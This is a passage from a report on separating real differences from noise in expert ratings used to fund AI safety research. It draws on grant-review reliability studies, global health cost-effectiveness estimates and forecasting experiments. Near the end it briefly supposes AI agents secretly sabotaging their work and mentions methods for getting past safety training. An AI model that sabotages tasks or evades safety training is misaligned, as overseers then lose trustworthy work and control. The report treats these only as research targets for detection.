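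Irregular also has a commercial interest in the results, which the paper discloses. The company sells security assessments and red-teaming (simulated attacks), and its researchers helped design the workshop. Auditing methods and standards for red-teaming ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness.

*Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) is a much larger study, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk rather than projects. They thought that 18 of the 24 each has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carry on as they are. These answers can help a funder see where harm might come from, but a large risk may be very hard to reduce. Comparing projects would also require estimates of how much each one would lower the risk, and at what cost.

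### How the question affects the spread

The size of the differences that each exercise reported depended heavily on how people could answer:

| Exercise | Form of the result | Highest value ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's research works | Ratios of any size | 40 million for the average participant |
| Alexander's goods | Median number of researchers | 93 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' promise score | Product of two averages from 1 to 5 | 4.6 |
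| Gekker and colleagues' importance score | Average of scores from −10 to 100 | 5.4 |
| Gekker and colleagues' cost-effectiveness | Importance divided by effort and existing work | Roughly 100 |

The exercises covered different things, so the form of the answer can't be the only reason for these gaps. Confidential computing allows a closer comparison because experts rated it in both of the last two surveys. Both groups thought it very important but hard to achieve. Yet in O'Brien and colleagues' survey it scored 15.67, which made the top area only 1.4 times as promising, while in Gekker and colleagues' survey the top project was roughly 100 times as cost-effective. A funder who read only O'Brien and colleagues might spread money across many areas, while one who read only Gekker and colleagues might refuse to fund confidential computing at all.

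## How can true differences be separated from noise in expert ratings?

O'Brien and colleagues' ranking of research areas would have changed if a different 53 researchers had responded. Part of the spread in the areas' average ratings reflects real differences between the areas and would probably have reappeared, while the rest depends on who answered. Statisticians can estimate the size of each part by treating every rating as a sum of separate effects.

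### The parts of a rating

When raters estimate value directly, the sum works best on a logarithmic scale, because errors in such estimates tend to multiply:

rating = overall mean + project effect + rater effect + project-by-rater effect + occasion error

The project effect is how far a project's average rating would lie above or below the overall mean if every potential rater rated it many times. The rater effect is one person's tendency to rate everything high or low. For example, someone who doubles every estimate adds about 0.3 to its base-10 logarithm. The project-by-rater effect is one person's particular opinion of one project, such as a preference for work that resembles their own. Occasion error is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same project on another day.

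Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, call rater effects "level noise" and project-by-rater effects "pattern noise", terms they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. How much of this an analyst can separate depends on who rated what:

| Who rates what | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| Each project has its own raters | Project effects, with everything else lumped together as noise |
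| Everyone rates every project once | Project effects and rater effects, with personal opinions and occasion error lumped together |
| Everyone rates every project, and some people rate the same projects again | All four |

When projects have different raters, one project may rank higher only because its raters were more generous. Having everyone rate every project avoids this, because a harsh rater then lowers all the averages equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

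A funder can learn how to reduce the noise by having the same people rate the same work more than once. Asking them again a month later averages out occasion error, but only adding new raters averages out personal opinions. Sempere's participants did something similar when they valued each grant by two methods, although some of the conflict between their answers may come from the change of method.

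### Reliability by hand

Reliability is the share of the variance in average ratings that comes from differences between projects. For an average of n raters who all rate the same projects,

reliability = project variance ÷ (project variance + noise variance ÷ n)

Noise variance here covers personal opinions and occasion error. If each project has its own raters, it also includes the variance of the rater effects.

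Suppose two raters estimate the value of four projects. The numbers in brackets are rounded base-10 logarithms.

| Project | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average of the logarithms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 (1.0) | 1 (0.0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| F | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| G | 32 (1.5) | 32 (1.5) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| H | 316 (2.5) | 32 (1.5) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Rater 1's logarithms are 0.5 higher on average, so Rater 1 is about three times as generous. The differences between the two raters' logarithms have a variance of 0.333. Each difference contains noise from both raters, so the noise variance of a single rating is half that, or 0.167.

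The averages have a variance of 0.417. Averaging two raters halves the noise variance, so noise accounts for 0.083 of this and differences between projects for the remaining 0.333. The reliability of the two-rater average is therefore 0.333 ÷ 0.417 = 0.80. The same formula gives 0.67 for one rater and 0.91 for five. If each project had its own pair of raters, differences in the raters' generosity would no longer cancel, and reliability would fall to 0.73.

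This estimate is very rough because it is based on only four projects and two raters. If all the projects were equally good, noise alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in nine.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss true differences. In the invented grid from the start of the report, three raters valued projects A to D, whose true values ran from 2 to 10. The same steps give a noise variance of 0.462, so noise alone should give the three-rater averages a variance of 0.154. Their actual variance is 0.139. Subtracting gives an estimated true variance between projects of −0.015, and an analyst would normally report a reliability of zero, even though the best project is worth five times as much as the worst.

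*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that wrongly estimating zero true difference between proposals is a common hazard when each has only two or three reviewers. Standard methods give an estimate of exactly zero whenever the proposals' average ratings vary less than expected from noise alone, which can easily happen by chance. A Bayesian estimate avoids the exact zero, but with so little data it depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

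### How much of the 2025 survey is noise?

O'Brien and colleagues published the average ratings and the number of raters for each of their 76 ranked areas, which is enough for a rough version of this calculation. It can show how much of the spread in the agreement scores would probably reappear with new raters, but not how much the areas differ in value.

The average importance ratings have a variance of 0.435 across areas. If people's ratings of a single area typically have variance v, an average of n ratings contains noise with variance v ÷ n. The mean of 1 ÷ n across the areas is 0.185, so noise should contribute about 0.185 × v to that variance of 0.435. For tractability, the variance of the averages is 0.242 and the mean of 1 ÷ n is 0.190.

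The value of v is harder to estimate because the survey reports it only for the five areas with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, all of which have at least five raters. Averaged over the two questions, v is at most 0.47 in the first group and at least 1.81 in the second, so it should lie between those figures for the other areas with a reasonable number of raters.

| Assumed variance within an area | Noise as a share of the spread in importance | Noise as a share of the spread in tractability |
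|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 79% |
| 1.8 | 77% | Over 100% |

Noise can't account for more than 100% of the spread in the long run, so either a variance of 1.8 is too high for tractability or the areas hardly differ in tractability. At a variance of about 1.27, noise would account for the whole spread in tractability. If the variance is 1.0, a middle guess, more than half the spread in importance is real, meaning that similar experts would reproduce it, but only about a fifth of the spread in tractability is. A funder could therefore put some weight on which areas these experts think are important, but very little on which ones they think $10 million would advance.

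Moon (2025), in *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, uses the same subtraction for government policies, taking the average sampling variance away from the variance of the estimates to find out how much the policies really differ. The next step is to pull each estimate towards the average, and to pull the noisier ones further:

adjusted rating = overall average + reliability × (area's average − overall average)

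Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow had the highest possible importance rating, 5.00, but only three people rated it. Overseeing and monitoring AI agents had a rating of 4.67 from nine people. If the variance within each area is 1.0, the reliabilities of these ratings are 0.43 and 0.69. Adjusting them toward the overall average of 3.82 gives 4.33 and 4.41, which moves agent monitoring into first place for importance. The gap between the highest and lowest areas shrinks from 3 points to about 1.4.

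These adjustments assume that the people who rated an area were a random sample of experts, but respondents chose their own categories. Areas in different categories therefore had different raters, and an area's rank depends on how strict its raters were as well as on its merits. Five of the nine lowest-scoring areas are branches of theory with three raters each. These may well have been the same three people, and if they were strict, they lowered the scores of all five areas.

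Raters' enthusiasm for their own field is a worse problem than their strictness. The team mainly invited researchers who were lead authors on important papers in each area. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as a strong sign that there are good opportunities to fund, but we would expect much the same result if people think well of their own field. They acknowledge that they couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous. If everyone who rates an area is equally fond of it, their ratings will agree, and the calculation above will count that fondness as a real difference between areas.

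### Scientists who score the same grant applications

Science funders have far more ratings to study than anyone in AI safety. The most discouraging result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer et al., 2018), which recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists gave 83 ratings to 25 real applications. The estimated reliability of a single rating was zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). Pier and colleagues concluded that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the proposed research. Others have since cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

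NIH had already funded all 25 applications, though, so the sample lacked weak ones. UW–Madison, where the research took place, noted the prior funding when it announced the findings. Excluding weak applications reduces the variance between projects but not the noise, so reliability falls.

Erosheva and colleagues estimated the reliability of ratings for 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality. It was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for an average of three. The figures for 72 biomedical applications were nearly the same, at 0.37 and 0.64. But when they kept only the best-rated NIH applications, the estimated reliability dropped to zero once the group included less than 69% of the total.

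That demonstration probably exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes some of the random variation between average scores along with the real differences. In the simulated review, earlier NIH reviewers had selected the applications.

The rater model gives a rough estimate of how much preselection lowers reliability. Suppose quality is normally distributed, a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34, and NIH funds the top 18%, the approximate figure Erosheva and colleagues give. If NIH selects using the average score of three separate reviewers, the reliability of a new reviewer's score among the funded applications is about 0.21. If NIH identifies the best 18% perfectly, it is about 0.10. Only the lower figure lies inside the interval of 0 to 0.14. Preselection therefore explains much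 of the result, but it explains the whole result only if NIH's process finds good applications better than averaging three scores would.

The relevant reliability figure also depends on the decision. A funder who must sort every application should use the figure for the full range, while one choosing from a shortlist of strong candidates should use the figure for that narrower range, where the candidates differ much less. The review article *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar pattern in comparisons of NIH scores with later results such as citations. The scores identified the top 2% but were almost no help between there and the top 20%, which is NIH's usual funding cutoff.

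The nine grants in Sempere's experiment had also already been through a selection process, so disagreement about them is weak evidence about whether the same people could tell a good proposal from a hopeless one.

Hesselberg and colleagues provide much more data, from 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. After exclusions, they analysed about 89,000 of them. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7:

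| Funder | Reliability of one review | Average number of reviews | Reliability of the average | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

The 0.75 in the last column is a common threshold for good reliability. When reliability is 0.50 and the funder backs the top-rated fifth of applications, only about 57% of its choices belong in the true top fifth, even if the reviewers have no errors in common.

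The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability, even though its reviewers disagreed the least. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, compared with 1.11 at the Cancer Society. Combining these with the reliabilities gives a noise variance of about 0.58 at Dam and 0.87 at the Cancer Society, but a project variance of only 0.13 at Dam and 0.36 at the Cancer Society. Dam's applications were harder to tell apart, which lowered its reliability. Reliability therefore depends on the projects as well as the reviewers, so it can't be carried over from health research to AI safety.

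When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for how harsh or lenient each reviewer generally was, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than the others, possibly because specialists notice more to argue about or because they get the most complex applications. A funder who brings in more interpretability experts to settle a dispute about interpretability might therefore widen it.

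Much of the remaining noise may come from the same person rating the same work differently at different times. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier study in which grant reviewers scored the same thing twice, so they ran one. Experienced reviewers scored short summaries of invented applications, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. The second form replaced the numbered scale with words such as "outstanding" to make the first answers harder to recall.

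When reviewers scored a summary of an excellent application twice, 61% of the variance between their overall scores persisted. This part reflects their general severity and their opinions of that application. The other 39% was occasion error, meaning variation in the same reviewer's scores from one occasion to the next. For three summaries with some weakness, 0%, 53% and 62% of the variance persisted, but only 26 to 30 people scored each of them twice. Reading a full proposal might produce steadier judgements than reading a summary. Even so, a grantmaker who scores a proposal, then scores it again two weeks later without checking the first score, would probably remove a fair amount of noise with little extra work.

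### Errors that every rater shares

Suppose an agenda is worth no more than average, but every rater has read the same persuasive essay in its favour. The essay adds roughly the same amount to everyone's rating of that agenda, which is exactly what real value would do. The variance that the model assigns to projects is therefore

measured project variance = true variance + variance of shared errors

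as long as the shared errors are unrelated to the true values. More raters don't help, because the error is in all of their ratings. Repeats don't help either, since people will still believe the essay next month. In the earlier example of three raters who were certain of the same wrong values, the reliability would be a perfect 1.0.

The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, an analysis of evaluations of research papers, acknowledges that two evaluators' scores will correlate if both track reality, but that they can also correlate just because the evaluators have similar prejudices.

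A single discussion can make a panel's members agree with each other without making them agree with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement in simulated NIH panels on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

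An analyst with only one panel's final scores would see strong agreement and infer that the applications differed greatly in quality. A second panel's scores show that most of that agreement came from something other than the applications, perhaps the views of whoever spoke first or most confidently. Sempere had no second group to compare with the one that discussed the nine grants.

Comparing separate panels reveals errors that arise within one panel, but not errors shared by everyone in a field as small as AI safety. Finding those shared errors requires comparing the ratings with outcomes, or with evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as an experiment that tests whether a method works.

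### What reliability is worth

A funder who picks the best-rated of several projects gains only as much as the ratings track the truth and the projects differ. If true values and ratings are both normal on a log scale, the highest of ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain from choosing that project over a random one is then

gain in log value = 1.54 × correlation of ratings with truth × true standard deviation

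Converted from base-10 logarithms into multiples, the gain is:

| Correlation with truth | True standard deviation of 0.3 | True standard deviation of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 35 |

Choosing the top-rated project is no better than choosing at random if ratings have zero correlation with true value, even if some projects are worth thousands of times more than others. When the true spread is small, even perfect ratings increase the expected value of the chosen project by less than a factor of three.

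The table compares typical results. Gains in expected value are smaller because picking at random occasionally yields an extremely valuable project, which raises its average result well above its typical one. At a correlation of 0.5, the top-rated project has about 1.6 times the expected value of a random one if the true standard deviation is 0.3, and about 3.9 times if it is 1.0. At a correlation of 1, the factors are 2.5 and 7.6, as in the earlier examples of learning ten projects' exact values.

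If raters share no errors, the correlation between their ratings and the true values is the square root of the ratings' reliability. A single review with a reliability of 0.25, about what the Norwegian funders get, has a correlation of 0.5. Averaging four such reviews raises the correlation to 0.76, and averaging ten raises it to 0.88. With a true standard deviation of 0.3, going from one reviewer to four improves the typical pick by about 30%, and going from four to ten improves it by another 14%. That further 14% might justify six more reviewers for a grant of several million dollars, but hardly for one of $50,000.

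The correlation and the true spread tend to rise together, because raters find it easier to rank projects that differ more. Suppose the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about three. If the true standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation is 0.51 and the gain is 1.7-fold. If the true standard deviation is 1.0 and the noise is the same, the correlation is 0.89 and the gain is 24-fold. A funder who doesn't know the true spread therefore can't tell how accurately the raters rank projects.

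Errors that reviewers share reduce the gain from choosing the top-rated project, and the funder can't detect this from the ratings. Suppose four reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.25, rate ten projects, and the measured standard deviation between projects is 1.0 after removing ordinary noise. The funder would expect the top-rated project to be worth about 15 times as much as a typical one. If half the measured variance comes from errors that all four reviewers share, the true standard deviation is 0.71 and the ratings' correlation with true value is 0.53, so the real gain is only about 3.8-fold.

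## What happened where forecasts and estimates could be checked?

Almost nobody can yet compare ratings of AI safety projects with what the projects achieved. But in global health, social science and some AI research, people have made estimates or forecasts and later obtained better evidence to check them against.

### Health programmes on paper

The second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) compares 107 health interventions, ranging from surgery for a type of cancer to free condoms. It measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and averting one DALY means preventing the loss of a year of healthy life. Todd summarised the estimates for 80,000 Hours:

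| Interventions | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Median | 5 |
| Mean | 23 |
| Mean of the top 25% | 79 |
| Mean of the top 2.5% | 250 |

The top 2.5% of the 107 interventions look about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and 11 times as cost-effective as the mean. But that is only about three interventions, so a single bad estimate could change these ratios a lot.

Toby Ord, who drew attention to the data in a 2013 paper, found that the better of two randomly chosen interventions was on average 100 times as cost-effective as the other. Pairs in which one intervention does almost nothing raise this average, and a typical pair differs by only about a factor of eight.

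The third edition, from 2017, has a similar pattern, with a median of 4, a mean of 17 and a value of 170 for the top 2.5%. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because two sets of estimates with equally large errors would have similar spreads even if they disagreed about which interventions were best.

### How much of the spread could be error?

Kaufman's *Effectiveness* reports that the cost-effectiveness estimates for 107 interventions have a standard deviation of 0.93 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the estimates are lognormally distributed, an intervention two standard deviations above the median has an estimated cost-effectiveness 72 times the median, and about two or three of the 107 would score at least that high.

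Anyone who picks an intervention for its high estimate has probably also picked one whose error happened to be favourable. Better evidence will therefore tend to bring the estimate down, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The correction works as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' ratings, but on a logarithmic scale: multiply the estimate's distance from the middle by its reliability, the square of the correlation between estimates and truth. For a correlation of 0.9, reliability is 0.81, and the estimate of 72 times the median shrinks to

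10^(0.81 × 1.86) ≈ 32 times the median.

For a correlation of 0.5, reliability is only 0.25, and the estimate shrinks to about 3 times the median.

| Correlation of estimates with truth | Typical ratio between two interventions | An estimate of 72 times the median shrinks to | Expected value compared with a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 72 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.3 | 32 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 11 | 5.4 |
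| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column is the most useful for a funder who would otherwise choose at random. At a correlation of 0.9, the intervention's lead over the median falls by more than half, but its lead over a random pick hardly changes. A random pick is worth the mean on average, and removing the error lowers the mean too, because some of the heavy tail that raised it was error.

The real data fit this model only roughly. A lognormal curve with this standard deviation has a mean about 10 times its median, but the actual mean is less than five times the median.

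Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Across several datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions looked 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean, and Todd guessed that the true figure was 3 to 10 times. In the lognormal model, a reduction that large corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. But Todd also allowed for other problems, such as the best opportunities already being funded, so his guess isn't an estimate of the correlation.

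Studies of the same kind of programme often disagree, which is one reason to doubt a correlation as high as 0.9. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. The typical result differed by almost 100% from the average of similar earlier studies, as Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*. If earlier studies found that a programme raised test scores by 10 points, the next result was about as likely to fall outside the range 0 to 20 as inside it. Part of this gap comes from real differences between places and part from error. A funder who repeats a programme somewhere new has to allow for both.

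Averaging many studies should remove some of the noise. In a British education toolkit that relies mostly on such averages, the top 2.5% of programmes were only 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean. Among 41 education programmes in poorer countries, the top 2.5% were 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. However, the British toolkit covers a narrower range of programmes, and 2.5% of 41 is a single programme.

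Errors can also change the ranking of interventions if some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose one intervention scores 72 times the median on weak evidence, with a reliability of 0.25, and another scores 20 times the median on good evidence, with a reliability of 0.8. Correcting for reliability shrinks the first to about 3 times the median and the second to about 11 times. A funder comparing a speculative AI safety project with a well-studied one would have to make the same kind of correction without knowing either reliability.

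### Bednets and deworming after closer study

In 2009, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, started with the interventions that had the highest estimates in the health data, then looked for charities that carried them out well. Its choices included insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria, and pills that treat intestinal worms. GiveWell recommended the same charities and spent years examining the evidence.

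The original estimate for bednets was 90 DALYs per $1,000, the eighth highest of the 107. By 2022, GiveWell estimated that nets saved a life for a little under $5,000 in some countries. If saving a life averts about 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or one fifteenth of the original estimate. Todd thinks the estimate fell mostly because the original figure contained errors, and partly because donors had used up the best opportunities.

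We can't tell from the fall how far bednets dropped relative to other interventions, because Todd had no equally careful estimates for the others. If all 107 estimates were 15 times too high, bednets would still be 18 times as good as the median. Bednets now look only 1.2 times as good as the old median of 5, but that compares a careful estimate with a rough one.

Deworming is a better test of relative value. The original estimate for deworming was 333 DALYs per $1,000, 3.7 times the estimate for nets. By 2022, GiveWell considered the two about equally cost-effective. Todd says the deworming estimate fell about tenfold, but his own figures imply a fall of about 55-fold.

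GiveWell also changed its view of why deworming might be worthwhile. It now thinks the pills probably have little effect, but are cheap enough that a small chance of greatly increasing children's incomes later in life matters. Measured by health benefits alone, as in the original data, deworming has fallen even further.

Giving What We Can chose these two interventions because their estimates were high, and high estimates are the most likely to fall. In the lognormal model, an estimate 18 times the median would typically shrink to 10 times the median if the correlation is 0.9, and to about twice the median if it is 0.5. The estimate for bednets fell by more than either figure implies, which fits a low correlation better than a high one unless most of the fall was common to all the interventions.

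GiveWell still recommended the bednet charity more than ten years after Giving What We Can picked it from the list. The original estimates greatly exaggerated how much good nets do per dollar, but they helped donors find a good charity.

### 208 experts and a button-pressing task

Experiments can test forecasts more directly. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, earning one point per pair of presses. Each worker saw one of 18 versions of the instructions. Some offered the worker money for points, some offered money to charity, and others only asked the worker to try hard or compared them with other people.

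Academic experts in economics and psychology saw the average scores for three of the 18 versions and forecast the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 experts, received complete forecasts from 208, and didn't look at the 15 results until the experts had finished.

The average forecast was off by 94 points per treatment, about 5% of the typical score. Individual experts were off by 169 points on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging just five randomly chosen experts gave most of this improvement, cutting the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 cut it to 99.

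The published results also make it possible to compare the spreads that a funder might confuse. Each figure below is a standard deviation in points, calculated from DellaVigna and Pope's tables:

| What varies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Actual scores across the 15 treatments | 167 |
| The experts' average forecasts across the 15 treatments | 115 |
| One typical expert's forecasts across the 15 treatments | 210 |
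| Different experts' forecasts for one treatment | 191 |

Experts' forecasts for the same treatment differed slightly more than the treatments themselves did. A typical expert's own forecasts also exaggerated the differences between treatments, because noise added to the spread. Averaging the experts' forecasts removed most of that noise, but the averages understated the differences by about a third. An outsider could not have used any of these three spreads to work out how much the treatments differed.

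The differences between treatments were almost entirely real. Each treatment had about 550 workers, so the error in its average score was only about 27 points. DellaVigna and Pope corrected for this error in their companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?*, and the scores barely changed.

The experiment also shows how large shared errors can be. The reliability formula used for grant reviews gives one expert's forecasts a reliability of about 0.30, almost the same as a single review at the Norwegian Cancer Society. It gives the average of 208 experts' forecasts a reliability of about 0.99. If the experts' errors had been independent, their average forecasts would have correlated with the results at more than 0.99. The actual correlation was 0.77, so about 40% of the variance in the average forecasts was unrelated to how well the treatments worked, and asking another 200 similar experts would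 have changed that share very little.

Many of the forecasters made the same mistakes. They expected that a payment of only one cent per 1,000 points might insult workers and reduce their effort. On average, they forecast that workers offered this payment would score 1,657 points, but the workers scored 1,883. They also underestimated, by about 180 points, how much workers would score when offered a bonus for reaching at least 2,000 points.

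Still, a funder could have made good use of the average forecasts. They ranked 88 of the 105 pairs of treatments correctly. The treatment with the highest forecast came fourth of 15. It scored 191 points above the average treatment, while the best one scored 247 points above it. DellaVigna and Pope also collected 42 earlier papers on eight of the comparisons, and predictions from those papers were off by more than twice as much as the experts' average forecasts.

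### Experts knew the level better than the order

DellaVigna and Pope put the same questions to students and to other online workers:

| Forecasters | Average error of one person (points) | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 171 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
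| 160 business students | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

A rank correlation of 1 means someone put all 15 treatments in the right order, and 0 means their order was no better than random. The academics had much smaller errors than the online workers, but individual academics were no better at ranking than individual online workers. As a group, the online workers ranked the treatments almost perfectly.

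The two measures can disagree because many online workers guessed too low for every treatment. A quarter of them put the average score at least 200 points below the real one. In terms of the earlier model, the workers misjudged C, the part that all the treatments share, but were as good as the experts at judging S, the part specific to each. A funder choosing between projects in the same field mostly needs to judge S.

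Among the academics, full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and those who had written a paper on the topic of a treatment didn't forecast its result any better. Accuracy on other questions did help to identify good forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope used this and a few other clues to select the most promising fifth of the students, whose average error on the remaining treatments was 150 points, compared with 175 for the academics. The same method barely helped to identify better forecasters among the academics, whose accuracy varied less.

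Expertise could still help in judging AI safety work, because an undergraduate might not be able to follow an interpretability proposal, whereas anyone can understand a button-pressing task. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* also points out that no established theory predicts how people will respond to these incentives, so the experts had to rely on intuition. By contrast, physicists would do far better than the public at predicting how fast an object will fall. Judging which agenda will prevent an AI catastrophe seems closer to predicting responses to incentives, since no tested theory gives the answer.

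The treatments also differed far less than people think AI safety projects differ in value. The best treatment scored only 1.4 times as high as the worst, so the experiment can't show whether experts would notice a project worth 100 times as much as the others.

### A hundred social science projects

A much larger collection of forecasts has produced similar results. Researchers can post a planned study on the Social Science Prediction Platform and ask people to predict its results. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts in total, and results were available for 66 of the projects.

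Forecasters tended to overestimate how well the treatments would work, but the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, though expertise in the particular field didn't help.

Overestimating the effects of two programmes can shrink the ratio between them or leave it unchanged. Suppose the true effects are 1 and 10. If forecasters double both, they predict 2 and 20, and the ratio stays at 10. If they add 5 to both, they predict 6 and 15, and the better programme looks only 2.5 times as good.

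Doubling of the true effect can't be the whole explanation, because people also predict benefits from programmes that turn out to have none. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were far too optimistic about one such programme, and information about a pilot did little to change their predictions. People who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to evidence that the programme was ineffective.

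This kind of optimism makes true differences look smaller than they are. If many AI safety projects achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal, optimistic evaluators may give all of them moderately good scores. Forecast errors can therefore hide a heavy tail as well as make one appear where none exists.

DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. This is a problem for the common method of combining estimates by giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. In Sempere's exercise on nine grants, that method would have given the most weight on the Oxford grant to the participant who put its value between 48 and 90, and almost none to the one whose range was 0.1 to 1,000. The more confident participant may have known more, but the forecasting results give no reason to assume so.

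The Social Science Prediction Platform suggests averaging even a small number of forecasts, giving more weight to people who have been accurate before, and shrinking the result towards realistic benchmarks. A funder of AI safety can easily average forecasts and could start recording how accurate each forecaster is. Shrinking the result requires knowing how large the effects of similar projects have usually been, and AI safety has no such benchmark.

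### Fifty-four ways to get people to the gym

Some researchers test dozens of interventions at once on the same population, which removes many of the differences between studies that make the health data hard to compare. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) reports a trial with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise.

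About 45% of the programmes increased weekly gym visits by a statistically significant amount, between 9% and 27%. The most successful one gave people a small reward for coming back after they missed a planned workout. Only 8% of the programmes had a significant effect that lasted beyond the four weeks. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

The judges may have done worse than the forecasters in the button-pressing study because their task was harder. Many of the gym programmes shared the same ingredients, such as reminders and small rewards, so their true effects were probably closer together. Measurement error then has more influence on the measured ranking, and even someone who knew the true effects wouldn't predict it exactly.

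The same error affects the top result. If all 54 programmes were equally good, luck alone would put the top scorer about 2.3 standard errors above the average. The 27% increase therefore probably overstates how well the winning programme would do if the gym ran it again. A large trial is still a far better guide than the forecasts were, and the gym can repeat the test with only the leading programmes.

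AI safety funders could copy this approach where several methods aim at the same measurable result. For example, if ten teams each proposed a way to detect when an AI agent is secretly sabotaging its work, a funder could test all ten on the same set of agents. If the gym study is any guide, the funder should be reluctant to drop eight of them before the test based on expert opinion.

### Predicting the results of AI research

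Studies of AI research come closer to the judgements that safety funders make. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A language model that the researchers had trained on earlier pairs and given access to related papers was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of test pairs, which covered more fields, the model was right 77% of the time.

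Converting these percentages to correlations makes them easier to compare with the earlier results. If forecasts and outcomes are both normally distributed, picking the better of two options 64% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 with the truth, and picking it 77% of the time corresponds to about 0.75. A typical expert in the button-pressing study had a correlation of 0.45, about the same as the trained model's on language processing.

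Every idea in the test had been good enough to publish, so the human experts' poor result doesn't mean that researchers can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Hopeless ideas were also missing from the grant applications, all of which the NIH had already funded.

Ideas can also look better before anyone has tried them. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had originally preferred the model's ideas, but after seeing the finished projects, they lowered their scores for those ideas much more than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. Their first scores contained an error that favoured a whole class of ideas, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have removed it.

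Some AI safety work, such as research on detecting sabotage or resisting attacks, also produces results that someone can score. A funder could ask grantmakers and AI systems to forecast those results, then give more weight to the more accurate forecasters.

A good record on such forecasts is much weaker evidence about the value of a project. A forecaster who backs the wrong method for detecting sabotage finds out when the test results arrive, but someone who favours the wrong research agenda may not find out for decades, if ever. A funder also needs to know more than a method's test score, because a method may detect sabotage very well in tests but prevent no catastrophes, perhaps because AI companies don't adopt it or the real danger comes from elsewhere.

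If the other parts of a project's value are independent of the test result, and the forecaster knows nothing about them, then

correlation with value = correlation with result × √(share of the variance in value that the result explains)

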